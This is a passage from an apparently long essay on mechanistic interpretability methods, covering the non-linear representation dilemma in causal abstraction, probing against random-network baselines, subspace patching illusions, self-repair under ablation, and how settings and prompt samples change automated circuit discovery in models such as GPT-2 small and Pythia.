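Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a limit the test is almost empty. Their theorem has five premises:

1. **The inputs can be listed**, even if the list never ends. This is true of text and of digital images.
2. **No layer loses information about the input**, so different inputs always give different activations.
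3. **Every output is reachable from every layer.** For each possible output, some activation vector at that layer leads to it.
4. **The network is big enough** to give each of the algorithm's variables its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. **The network solves the task**, so it agrees with the algorithm whenever nobody intervenes.

If all five premises hold, some alignment map matches the network to the algorithm perfectly under every interchange intervention. The proof builds the map layer by layer. Premises 1 and 2 ensure that a layer's activations identify the input, and there are many more real numbers than inputs. So $\phi$ can turn each activation vector into a code in which every coordinate identifies the whole vector. The coordinate reserved for $S$ then contains $S$ only in the sense that a long enough lookup table could recover it,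 and it contains $a$, $b$ and $c$ in the same sense.

We now replace the base code's $S$ coordinate with the source's. Unless the two codes were already the same, the resulting mixture doesn't occur in any ordinary run, so the prover can choose where $\phi^{-1}$ sends it. The mixture identifies both inputs, so the prover can calculate that the algorithm would output 12. By premise 3, some activation vector makes the network output 12. Small changes to that vector don't alter the output, so infinitely many vectors work. The prover assigns a different one to each mixture, which keeps the map reversible.

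The construction does not depend on $S$ being $a + b$. Another algorithm could get the same total by computing $D = a - b$ first and then $D + 2b + c$. With base (1, 2, 3) and source (5, 7, 6), this algorithm predicts an output of 5 after the swap. The construction maps that mixture of base and source values to activations that lead to 5, so the map does all the arithmetic.

Premises 2 and 3 are the most open to doubt, because a layer can discard information and a language model's final layer may be unable to rank some tokens first. Still, Sutter and colleagues prove that, ignoring rounding, transformers with random initial weights satisfy premise 2 with probability one. They also fed 1.28 million inputs to a small trained network and found no two with identical activations.

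### From existence proof to experiment

The theorem establishes only that a suitable map exists. Sutter and colleagues tested whether gradient descent can find one, using three kinds of map. The simplest selects single neurons, the next is the rotation used in the original method, and the most flexible is a reversible neural network.

The first task was to say whether $(x_1 = x_2) = (x_3 = x_4)$, where each $x$ is a list of four numbers. A small three-layer network learned to do this almost perfectly. For the algorithm that first computes the two inner equalities, IIA fell substantially in the third layer with a rotation, but was close to its maximum at every layer with the flexible map. An analyst who used only the rotation would naturally read the drop as showing where the network stops keeping the two equalities separate. The most flexible map reached over 80% IIA even before the network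 was trained.

One algorithm, which copies $x_1$ unchanged and does everything else in a single step, was an exception. Its IIA stayed around 50% for all three maps, about what guessing would give on a yes-or-no task. This probably reflects the limits of the flexible map. When the team cut the training set from 1.28 million examples to 1,000, the map scored over 99% on the examples it had trained on. On the full set it could not get past 55%, so training can fail to find a map even when one exists in theory.

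The second task was indirect object identification, tested on Pythia language models, which have checkpoints from many stages of training, with between 31 million and 410 million parameters. The proposed algorithm had one intermediate variable, recording whether the second clause repeats the first name or the second. Only the two larger models learned the task, yet the flexible map matched the algorithm to models of every size, and the match was perfect on randomly initialised models. The 410-million-parameter model began to do the task only around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map gave almost perfect IIA at every step from the start. Maps of one or two layers reached that level later in training, and a rotation came close only once training was complete. The overall pattern held in a rerun with five training seeds, though the team could not find a match for one seed and attributed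 this to poor training of the map.

The untrained models don't implement the algorithm under the formal definition, because they fail the task on ordinary runs, where there is no intervention. Applying $\phi$ and then inverting it without a swap returns the original activations, so $\phi$ can't improve accuracy on those runs. IIA doesn't reflect this failure because it measures accuracy only on swapped runs. Reporting ordinary accuracy alongside IIA would catch this particular mistake.

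It wouldn't detect the one in the team's third experiment, which I think is the most damaging because the right answer was known in advance. Let $P$, $Q$ and $R$ stand for three equality checks. The formulas $(P \wedge Q) \vee (Q \wedge R)$ and $Q \wedge (P \vee R)$ always give the same result, but their intermediate steps differ.

The team trained some networks to carry out the first formula and others the second, tying the intermediate values to chosen neurons in the second layer. Every network solved the task more than 99.9% of the time. With single neurons or a rotation, IIA at that layer was perfect for the algorithm the network was trained to carry out. For the other algorithm, it was about 75% in networks trained on the first formula and about 65% in those trained on the second. With the flexible map, these differences almost disappeared.

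A network that passed on only $P \wedge Q$ and $Q \wedge R$ could not support the second formula, because both values are false whenever $Q$ is false, regardless of $P$ and $R$. The flexible map presumably relied on residual information about the input that the network did not use.

### Restricting the map

The simplest reply is to go back to rotations, which gave correct results on the networks with known algorithms. This assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks store variables along directions in activation space. If a network stores a variable in some other way, the search will return a low score and the researcher may reject a correct algorithm. The third-layer drop in the equality task could therefore mean that the network had already merged the two equalities, or that it still kept them apart in a form that no rotation can isolate. The flexible map scores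 well in both cases, so it can't distinguish between them. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma.

The evidence is mixed on whether networks store information linearly. Researchers have found days of the week arranged in a circle and numbers arranged along a helix. Linear methods can still handle shapes like these. A circle, for example, lies in a plane, and a rotation can isolate that plane so that all of it can be swapped at once. Other findings, such as the way some recurrent networks store sequences, look non-linear in a stronger sense.

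The design of transformers gives some support to the restriction. An attention head reads the residual stream through matrix multiplication, so apart from rescaling, it can directly pick up only what lies along some set of directions. If a variable takes an eight-layer network to decode, the next head cannot use it, although several later layers together might extract it.

Sutter and colleagues sometimes found that IIA with a rotation was higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, which suggests that even a rotation can supply part of the solution.

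### Testing on unfamiliar inputs

The map in the proof is an extreme case of overfitting, since it needs an entry for every pair of inputs. It therefore seems natural to require that a map work on new inputs. The Pythia experiments used separate sentences for training and testing, but the same names appeared in both. When the team used entirely new names in the test set, they could no longer match the algorithm to the untrained 410-million-parameter model, even with a flexible map. For the trained model, the flexible map still matched perfectly and the rotation did reasonably well.

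This result is encouraging because the test separated a model that had learned the task from one that hadn't. The test assumes that a network encodes a variable in the same way for new inputs as for old ones. A network that memorised its answers case by case might fail the test even if the researcher had described its procedure correctly.

However, testing on new inputs doesn't always expose a bad map. In the equality task, the inputs are random decimals, so practically every test input is new, yet the flexible map still scored over 80% on an untrained network. This is probably because equality is an easy rule to learn, and a map that has learned it can apply it to new numbers whether or not the network does. Good generalisation therefore rules out memorisation by the map, but it doesn't show that the network computes the rule.

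### Charging for complexity

Another option is to allow any map but penalise complicated ones, for example by maximising

$$\mathrm{IIA}(\phi) - \lambda\, C(\phi),$$

where $C$ measures the map's complexity and $\lambda$ sets the price. This assumes that networks keep the variables they use in a form that is simple to read. The Pythia results fit that assumption, because the map needed to match the algorithm became simpler as the model learned the task.

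Choosing $C$ and $\lambda$ is difficult. Researchers who use probes faced the same problem, since a powerful enough probe can learn a property for itself. They tried controls for memorisation, trade-off curves and measures of description length, but Sutter and colleagues note that they never settled on an answer. Raising $\lambda$ from a small value to a large one changes the preferred map from an eight-layer one to a rotation, so whether an algorithm counts as a correct description can depend on a number that nothing in the network determines.

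There is still a good reason to count complexity in some form. Ayonrinde and Jaburi link understanding to compression. On their view, an explanation helps when it is much shorter than the data it accounts for. The alignment map is part of the explanation, since without it the algorithm's variables refer to nothing in the network. A two-line algorithm therefore achieves very little compression if its map is as complicated as the network.

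An easier precaution is to run the same search on an untrained network and compare the scores. This would have revealed the perfect score on untrained Pythia models, but it would not show which of two algorithms a trained network uses. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) recommend such baselines for interpretability methods generally. They conclude from the triviality result that anyone auditing a finding must also examine the assumptions behind it.

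### Is a formal match necessary or sufficient?

A formal match is not enough for a mechanistic explanation. If the map is unrestricted, the match is almost worthless as evidence, because the networks with known algorithms matched the wrong algorithm about as well as the right one. Restricting the map makes the match informative, but the evidence is only as strong as the case for the restriction. Even then, several algorithms may match. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that evidence generally identifies a class of hypotheses that the available interventions can't tell apart. They compare this to two iron filings, one magnetised, that look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet. Similarly, the first trial in the adding example couldn't distinguish the three pairings, because they all predicted 12. Joshi and colleagues therefore want researchers to state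 which interventions they used and which alternatives those interventions leave open.

Whether a match is necessary depends on how complete the explanation is meant to be. The claim that a network stores $a+b$ in a particular place and uses it to compute the total implies that swapping in a different value there will change the total accordingly. If the patched network gives the wrong answers, the claim is wrong about the variable, the place or the use. So a complete account of the algorithm must pass this test, at least approximately, using its own mapping from variables to parts of the network. A sketch with acknowledged gaps, like the account of indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, implies fewer predictions and can be useful without a full match.

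Failing to find a match is much weaker evidence against an algorithm. The search may have used too simple a map or trained it badly, as probably happened with the Pythia seed that failed to align. The network may also store two copies of a variable, so that when one is swapped, the other still determines the output.

A match is most convincing when the researcher has little freedom to create it. Wang and colleagues, for example, swapped the outputs of whole S-Inhibition heads without training any map, and they had separate evidence of how later heads use those outputs. In the adding network, the equivalent would be to show from the weights how earlier layers compute $a+b$ and how later layers use it, so that the addition could not be coming from the map.

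## What can a single experiment on a network establish?

Wang and colleagues ran several kinds of experiment on GPT-2 small because no single kind could support their whole account. An experiment usually supports a narrower claim than the one a researcher would like to make. Suppose someone suspects that a model keeps track of which name a sentence repeats. The suspicion could mean any of five things, from weakest to strongest:

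| Claim | Example | What a test has to do |
|---|---|---|
| The information is present | The activations at the end of the prompt reveal which name is repeated | Recover it better than from a suitable control |
| The network uses it | Changing this information changes the answer | Change the information and nothing else |
| A component matters | The answer depends on head 8.6 | Remove or replace the head's output, allowing for other heads that fill in |
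| The component has a given role | Head 8.6 passes on the position of the repeated name | Separate this role from rival ones |
| The roles are organised in a given way | Head 8.6 affects the answer through the Name Movers | Intervene on connections or on combinations of parts |

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, draw most of these distinctions and compare each gap with one that neuroscientists met earlier. They don't intend the claims as a fixed sequence. A study may address only some of them, and its findings about organisation may show that heads were the wrong units to study.

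Joshi and colleagues sort evidence into three levels, following the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and use a model's refusal of harmful requests as their example. Observation can show that a layer's activations predict refusal, but not that the layer computes it. Intervention can show that changing those activations changes how often the model refuses the tested prompts, but not that the activations are *the* refusal mechanism or that the effect extends to new kinds of prompt. A counterfactual claim concerns one case, for example that a particular change would have made the model refuse a harmful request it answered.

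In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that about half could be read as stronger than their evidence allowed. That proportion depends heavily on how one reads ordinary verbs. For example, a researcher who writes that a layer "encodes" some information may mean only that a probe can find it there.

### Is the information there?

In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. They had used a standard analysis that tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes similar false findings in neural networks, where probes and other tools can produce plausible explanations even when every weight is random.

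The paper's remedy is to run the same analysis on random networks and compare. A researcher trains a probe on the real network and records its accuracy $T$, then resets the weights at random $B$ times, trains a new probe each time, and records the accuracies $T_1, \dots, T_B$. The p-value is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \text{number of } T_b \text{ that are at least } T}{B + 1}.$$

With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01. With 20, it is about 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

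The first trial used BERT, an older language model, and probes that classified film reviews as positive or negative. Probes on every layer of the trained model did far better than guessing, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on random networks at any layer. In the second trial, on parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers beat the random ones. The third used Pythia-160m and probes that predicted the latitude and longitude of named places. Its random baseline kept the trained token vectors and randomised only the transformer layers. The token vectors alone gave an $R^2$ (the share of variation that the probe accounts for) of about 0.45. Random layers reduced this to about 0.38 by the end. The trained layers did slightly better than the random baseline, and clearly better in the final layers.

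Random networks do so well because they still receive the words. A review that contains "terrible" is probably negative, and a random layer scrambles that word without erasing it. The control therefore separates what training added from what was already in the input. For sentiment, the test could not detect any addition, although the gap did widen in the later layers. This result doesn't show that BERT's layers lack information about sentiment. Random weights are also an easy baseline to beat, and the paper suggests other controls, such as shuffled labels and partly trained versions of the same model.

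### Does the network use it?

Even a probe that beats every control may be reading information that the network doesn't use. Hu and colleagues cite a study of human vision in which researchers could decode an object's category from many parts of the visual system, but only some of those signals predicted how people categorised the object. Language models likewise carry grammatical information that their task doesn't require. To test whether a network uses the information, a researcher has to change it and see whether the network's behaviour changes.

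Changing only that information is harder than it sounds. Patching a whole component replaces everything it carries, so researchers often patch a single direction. If $v$ is a direction of length one, the patched activation is

$$h' = h_{\text{base}} + \big(v \cdot h_{\text{source}} - v \cdot h_{\text{base}}\big)\,v,$$

which gives the base run the source run's value along $v$ and leaves the rest alone. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a patch can change the output exactly as predicted even when $v$ plays no part in ordinary runs.

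Their toy example is a network that copies a number $x$. It has three hidden units with values $h_1 = x$, $h_2 = 0$ and $h_3 = x$, and its output is $2h_2 + h_3$. Since the output ignores $h_1$ and $h_2$ is zero for every input, $h_3$ alone normally determines the output. With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, patching along the direction halfway between $h_1$ and $h_2$ changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1) and the output from 1 to 5. The patch therefore produces the source input's output without changing $h_3$. It picks up the difference between the two inputs from $h_1$, which is disconnected from the output, and changes the output through $h_2$, which is nonzero only because of the patch.

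Makelov and colleagues argue that this happens in real models. Using distributed alignment search, they found a direction inside an MLP layer of GPT-2 small that seemed to store the position of the names, although Wang and colleagues had found that this layer contributes almost nothing to the circuit. Disconnected directions are easy to find in an MLP layer because its output matrix maps many internal directions to zero. When the team patched only the part of their direction that the matrix doesn't map to zero, most of the effect disappeared. The same problem may explain why editing a fact in a language model can succeed at a layer that doesn't appear to store the fact.

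Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to the word "illusion" and to the test. In the toy network, $h_3$ is the agreed correct direction, but keeping only the part of it that affects the output gives 1.8 instead of 5, or 20% of the effect, so the test rejects it. Rescaling the shortened direction to length one, as Wu and colleagues say the original code did, gives 5 and preserves the whole effect. But the misleading direction then passes too, so the test still doesn't distinguish the two. Without the rescaling, the misleading direction keeps 40% of its effect, more than the correct one.

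They also point out that the output of the toy network equals $(h_1 + h_2) + (h_2 - h_1) + h_3$, which in ordinary runs is $x - x + x$. On this reading, the network holds several copies of $x$, two of which cancel, and the patch changes one of them. Makelov and colleagues accept that the two descriptions are equivalent, but find it implausible that nearly every MLP layer between two communicating components would contain such cancelling pairs. No patching experiment can distinguish the descriptions, because they predict the same result for every patch. The account with $h_3$ alone is simpler and is enough to explain the network's ordinary behaviour.

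The evidence from GPT-2 small is weaker than the evidence from the toy example. Wu and colleagues note that patches in the MLP layers produced the predicted name at most 4.2% of the time, although the model gets the task right 91.6% of the time. They would have read a score that low as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had measured how much of the logit difference the patch removed, which can be large even if the top answer rarely changes.

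A successful patch shows that a direction can control the output, but showing that the model uses that direction takes further evidence. Makelov and colleagues provided such evidence for another direction that encodes the same position information, this one in the residual stream. Wang's analysis had already shown which attention heads should write and read that information there, and further experiments confirmed that the direction carried it between those heads.

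### Does the component matter?

Ablation, which tests whether a component matters by removing it, can understate the component's importance because other components may compensate for the loss, as the backup heads in GPT-2 small do for the Name Movers. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found the same thing in factual recall, where knocking out one attention layer caused another to increase its effect. This compensation is odd because it protects the model against damage that it never suffers in normal use.

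Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured how common self-repair is. They ablated individual heads of Pythia-1B over a million tokens of its training data and compared the drop in the correct token's logit expected from losing the head's direct contribution with the drop that actually occurred. If a head directly adds 2.0 to a logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.5, the rest of the network has made up the other 1.5. To avoid measuring noise, they looked at the 2% of tokens where each head contributed most. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, including some in the last layer, where only the final rescaling can do the repairing. The repair was incomplete, so ablation usually left a small but noticeable effect.

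An ablation can also make a component look more important than it is. Hu and colleagues describe experiments on zebra finches in which suddenly silencing one brain region stopped the birds from singing, while permanently destroying it stopped them only temporarily. The sudden silencing had disrupted regions downstream. A neural network's weights are fixed, so it can't recover over days as a finch does, but an unusual replacement value can similarly disrupt later layers.

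These problems are one reason to distinguish sufficiency from necessity. As Joshi and colleagues explain, if patching a set of heads changes the answer, those heads are enough to change it. The result doesn't show that the behaviour depends on them, since another route might produce it without them. They treat necessity as a counterfactual claim. A researcher can test such a claim by running a network twice on the same prompt, once with the heads ablated, and comparing the outcomes. In medicine, by contrast, nobody can observe how the same patient would have done without the drug. A counterfactual about a concept, such as whether the model would have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful, is hard to test because it depends on knowing which activations amount to recognising harm.

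### What does the component do?

An experiment can show that a part matters without showing much about what it does. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested standard neuroscience methods on a simulation of the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I, whose workings engineers understand completely. They treated three video games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's behaviours.

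"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" removed each of the 3,510 transistors in a simulated microprocessor in turn and checked whether each of three games still started. Removing any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The remaining 385 mattered for some games but not others. Transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, and one game happened to need an operation that the others didn't. It would therefore be badly wrong to call a transistor that stops only *Donkey Kong* a "Donkey Kong transistor".

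Other methods did little better. The activity of five transistors varied strongly with the brightness of the latest pixel, although none of the five was directly involved in setting it. Granger causality, which checks whether one signal helps to predict another's future, correctly found that the chip's registers (small stores of data) affect its accumulator, which holds results. In one of the games, it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers.

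The study doesn't show that interventions are useless. Jonas and Kording think they would have learned more from removing transistors if the chip had been repeating a single mathematical operation. A game uses so many operations that when one is lost, an observer learns little about which one it was. They also didn't start with a hypothesis about any transistor's role, and they suggest that someone looking specifically for an adding circuit might have found one.

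Hu and colleagues recommend this more focused approach for networks. A researcher should state what operation a component performs, then work out where its effects should appear, which later quantities should change, and which should stay the same. Wang's tests of the S-Inhibition heads followed this pattern. Ablating those heads alone could not have shown whether they pass on a name or a position, because it would have harmed the model's performance in either case.

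### How do the parts work together?

Testing two parts one at a time often can't show whether they depend on each other, back each other up or work separately, even when their roles are known. Hu and colleagues give an example from mice. Before a mouse makes a planned movement, neurons on both sides of a region in the front of its brain show activity that predicts the movement. Each side might maintain this activity alone, or the two might support each other.

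When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity soon returned to the normal pattern. When they silenced both sides, the activity had not recovered by the time the mouse had to move. The best explanation is that either side can maintain the plan and can restore the other after a disturbance. Silencing only one side would have shown that activity recovers, but not what restores it.

The equivalent for a network is to ablate parts separately and together while recording how the remaining parts respond. Path patching can also test a single connection. Ten heads already form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, so in practice researchers need a hypothesis to choose which combinations to test.

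### Validation and identification

Validation checks whether an account of a mechanism agrees with the network on some measure, such as faithfulness. An account can pass every test so far even though several others would have passed too. Identification requires showing that the evidence, under stated assumptions, singles out that account.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* illustrates the difference with a very small network. Its input $x$ is 0 or 1, two internal units $A$ and $B$ each copy $x$, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Someone who tests circuits by setting everything outside them to 0 will find that $A$ alone reproduces the network perfectly. So does $B$ alone, and so do the two together. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help, because $A$ and $B$ are tied. Setting one unit to 1 when the input is 0 does settle it:

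| Circuit | Output if $A$ is set to 1 | Output if $B$ is set to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| $A$ alone | 1 | 0 |
| $B$ alone | 0 | 1 |
| $A$ and $B$ | 1 | 1 |
| The actual network | 1 | 1 |

Until someone runs this experiment, researchers should report that all three circuits fit. The example is easy because it has only three serious candidates and the decisive intervention is obvious. In a large network, a researcher may not know which pathways are redundant, or on which inputs.

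Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, argue that researchers routinely present validation as if it were identification. They want papers to state the assumptions behind their causal claims, as economists are expected to do. For activation patching, these would include the assumptions that the circuit covers every relevant pathway and that the patch doesn't activate a dormant one. They audited ten prominent papers and found none with a section devoted to such assumptions, though six discussed them in part. Five used a validation score as causal support without distinguishing validation from identification, and another three did so to some extent.

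They then extended the audit to 30 papers, with two people coding each one. They again reported no dedicated sections and counted 19 to 26 papers that substituted validation for identification, depending on how they settled disagreements.

Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately, so the results don't estimate how common the problem is. Only one person coded the first ten. For the 30, the coders saw only abstracts and basic details such as title and venue. An abstract rarely shows whether the body of a paper has a section on assumptions, so the zero out of 30 adds almost nothing to the zero out of ten. Agreement between the coders was also modest. Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.43 for whether a paper substituted validation for identification and only 0.26 for how far it disclosed its assumptions.

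Some of the audit's coding is also doubtful. Lin and Liu record no test in Wang's paper that could have counted against its assumptions, but the completeness test could have, and Wang and colleagues reported its unfavourable result. The audit is better evidence that the field lacks a convention for stating assumptions than that researchers never examine them.

### Statistical tests for circuits

One constructive response is to turn vague standards into tests that a circuit can fail. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, did this for six published circuits. Two came from transformers that researchers had compiled from a written program, so the right answer was known. The others were Wang's circuit, a circuit for choosing a later year in GPT-2 small, and two from tiny transformers: an induction circuit, which continues a repeated pattern,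 and a circuit that predicts variable names in Python documentation. They set three strict tests:

| Test | What it requires | Circuits that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit outscores the full model on about half of the prompts (40–60%) | Both compiled circuits |
| Independence | With the circuit knocked out, the remaining network's scores are unrelated to the full model's | Both compiled circuits, induction |
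| Minimality | Every connection matters more than connections added at random | Both compiled circuits, induction, Python |

Wang's circuit and the circuit for years both failed all three tests. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the connections from Wang's circuit, and about half from the circuit for years, with little loss of faithfulness.

They also devised easier tests that compare a circuit with random ones, and Wang's circuit did better on these. It was more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections, and knocking it out did more damage than knocking out random circuits of the same size. So it is far from an arbitrary collection of heads, though it isn't the compact, self-contained unit that the word "circuit" suggests.

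When the team replaced activations with values from altered prompts, knocking out the entire model did less harm than knocking out Wang's circuit alone. This anomaly disappeared when they replaced activations with zeros instead. They concluded that knockouts are not enough to judge a circuit.

A circuit passes a strict test whenever the data don't reveal a fault, which is more likely when the dataset is small or noisy. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their equivalence and independence tests miss a real fault, so a pass is weaker evidence than it may seem. A correct circuit can also fail. In the network with two copies of $x$, the correct circuit contains both $A$ and $B$, but it would fail the minimality test because removing either one alone changes nothing. Wang's version of minimality would accept both units, because removing $A$ matters once $B$ is gone. GPT-2 small has backup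 heads, so some of the connections that looked unnecessary in Wang's circuit may be real spare routes.

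## Would two competent analysts find the same mechanism?

Two analysts can draw different circuits for the same behaviour and both find support for their version. The tests may be too weak to distinguish between accounts that fit equally well, or the analysts may have got different results because they used different settings. The network may also produce the behaviour in more than one way, with each analyst finding only part of the mechanism. Agreeing on settings would remove a disagreement caused by the settings, but not one caused by weak tests. If the network produces the behaviour in several ways, a full account has to cover all of them.

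### Many accounts of a tiny network

The best evidence that several accounts can pass the usual tests comes from networks small enough for an exhaustive search. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler steps in several ways. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another is to check whether only the first input is 1, check whether only the second is, and output 1 if either check passes.

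The team searched from the network to an algorithm, and from an algorithm to the network. In the first search, they ran every possible sub-network on its own and kept the 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, and found an average of about 536 consistent readings per circuit, or 45,543 in total. In the second search, they took two candidate algorithms for XOR and looked for groups of neurons that matched the intermediate steps under interchange interventions. Both algorithms reached a perfect score, with a combined total of 159 different placements in the network.

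The circuit count probably exaggerates the disagreement, because adding a harmless connection to a perfect circuit produces another perfect circuit. The result for the algorithms is harder to dismiss because two different procedures passed the same interventional test in the same network, and the team had not trained a flexible map that could have made them pass.

As the networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, even though the search skipped the densest circuits, and the median number of algorithm placements rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one placement, and none had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the numbers, but only up to about four gates. The reduction is mildly encouraging for language models, which use the same weights for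 many tasks.

Méloux and colleagues accept that language models differ drastically from these toy models, but they want anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale to show why it would. They also found that preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one, though having several explanations matters less to someone who only wants to predict or control the outputs.

### How much do the settings decide?

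Wang and colleagues found their circuit for indirect object identification largely by hand. Researchers have since automated much of the search. A program scores each edge, or connection between components, by how much it affects the output, and the highest-scoring edges form the circuit. The analyst still has to choose how to score the edges, what to replace their values with and how many edges to keep.

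In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) measured how much such choices matter for GPT-2 small on that task. The study was motivated by the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document how their systems work. A circuit is poor documentation if a second analyst using the same tool would report an incompatible one. Mahale tested only options found in published software and registered the plan before running the main study.

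A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers dominate and how many components take part. The flip rate is the probability that two analyses chosen at random give different statements. Suppose four analyses give A, A, B and C. They form six pairs, and only the pair of As agrees, so the flip rate is 5/6, or 0.83. In general, if $n_c$ of $N$ analyses give statement $c$,

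$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c-1)}{N(N-1)}.$$

Mahale ran 15,840 combinations of settings, and 7,561 of them produced a statement. The flip rate among these was 73.2%. For the median pair of circuits, only 4% of the edges found in either circuit were in both. The most common statement, at 41.1%, attributed the behaviour to early layers and many components. The next, at 28.5%, attributed it to late layers and few components.

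Getting every analyst to agree on one of the seven choices would help only a little:

| Choice | Options | Flip rate if everyone agrees on it |
|---|---|---|
| Measure used to evaluate the circuit | 4 | 59.4% |
| Type of ablation | 7 | 70.1% |
| Objective used to score edges | 6 | 70.2% |
| Threshold for the circuit's size | 3 | 70.7% |
| Type of corrupted prompt | 4 | 70.9% |
| Wording of the prompts | 2 | 72.3% |
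| Seed that selects the prompts | 5 | 73.1% |

The headline figures need care because the circuits ranged from 10 edges to 10,000. A 10-edge circuit can overlap with a 10,000-edge circuit by at most 0.1%, even if the larger one contains all of it. Nearly a quarter of the pairs compared a 10-edge circuit with one of at least 5,000 edges, so differences in size alone account for some of the low overlap. These differences also weaken the contrast between early and late layers, because the early-layer statement came mostly from circuits with thousands of edges and the late-layer statement apparently came from very small ones. A mechanism's few strongest connections could lie in late layers while most of its parts lie earlier, so both statements could be true, although Mahale calls them contradictory.

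When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, the flip rate fell to 27.5%. Random circuits of matching size had a rate of 42.3%, so the search finds something real. But the 27.5% includes circuits of 5,000 edges or more, which had a flip rate of zero. These contain at least 15% of the model's edges, so they are hardly compact explanations. For circuits of 10 to 2,000 edges, the rate at each size was between 34% and 58%, which is a lot of disagreement about something as basic as which layers perform the computation.

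The study is also limited by having one author, one model and one task, though Mahale has registered a replication on Pythia-160m. The original plan had 18,480 combinations, but one of the seven scoring objectives crashed every time. Of the combinations that ran, 52% produced no circuit that met the threshold. That share was 0.3% for one evaluation measure and 78% for another. The study compares automated searches, without the tests Wang and colleagues used to work out what each head does. Those tests might have eliminated many of the competing circuits.

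### Scores and samples

Picking the most faithful circuit may not settle the matter, because faithfulness also depends on settings. Mahale reports that Miller, Chughtai and Saunders found in 2024 that faithfulness scores can change greatly with seemingly minor details of the ablation, so a score partly reflects the researcher's choices.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of testing a circuit. The strict test keeps only the chosen edges intact. A common, looser test keeps every outgoing edge of any component that has at least one chosen edge. For one set of edges in Pythia-1.4B, accuracy was 85 percentage points higher on the looser test, so a reader who saw only the looser test's score would think the circuit nearly complete.

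The circuit an analyst finds also depends on the sample of prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, drew 100 new samples from the same set of prompts and repeated the search on each. Across three models and three tasks, the resulting circuits overlapped by 56% on average. The researchers point out that some of this instability may be noise that more data or a better method would remove, so it doesn't prove that the right circuit is impossible to identify even with unlimited data (non-identifiability).

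They traced some of the noise to variation between prompts. In GPT-2 small, the exact effect of patching an edge had a standard deviation across prompts of about half its mean. Edge attribution patching, a popular shortcut that estimates these effects from gradients, often produced a standard deviation larger than the mean. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average overlap between resampled versions exceeds 80%.

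Some of their circuits reproduced the model's behaviour poorly. For indirect object identification in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the circuits had between 3 and 12 edges and gave a different answer from the full model on at least 69% of prompts. Even large differences between such circuits may reveal little about the mechanism behind the behaviour.

Part of the disagreement between samples comes from the scoring method. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) changed how the gradient method weights each step between the corrupted and the clean prompt. Their circuits were about as faithful as those from the standard method and overlapped across samples at least as much, and often more.

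### Networks with more than one route

The same study found variation that better scoring did not remove. Wu, Tonin and Cevher gave GPT-2 small 1,000 prompts that test subject–verb agreement, such as "The book on the table", and found a circuit for each prompt separately. The circuits fell into two groups by sentence template. They overlapped substantially within each group but shared almost no edges between groups. Templates also affected the circuits for two other tasks and in a second model.

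An analyst who averages over both templates will get a mixture of two circuits, and two analysts who use different templates will get different answers that may both be correct. A task with one name in English need not be one phenomenon in the network. Wu, Tonin and Cevher doubt that anyone can find a complete circuit for a task that people can phrase in countless ways. That may be too pessimistic, since the phrasings could still fall into a few groups, as they did here.

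A network can also use several routes at once on a single prompt. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite research on Llama-2 7B in which parallel pathways contributed the same answer while the model reasoned step by step. One drew on the question, another on worked examples in the prompt and a third on the model's earlier reasoning. The backup heads in GPT-2 small differ slightly because they mostly take over after an ablation. In either case, an automated search that needs only one route may drop the others, and small differences in the data can determine which one it keeps.

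### Features that depend on the training run

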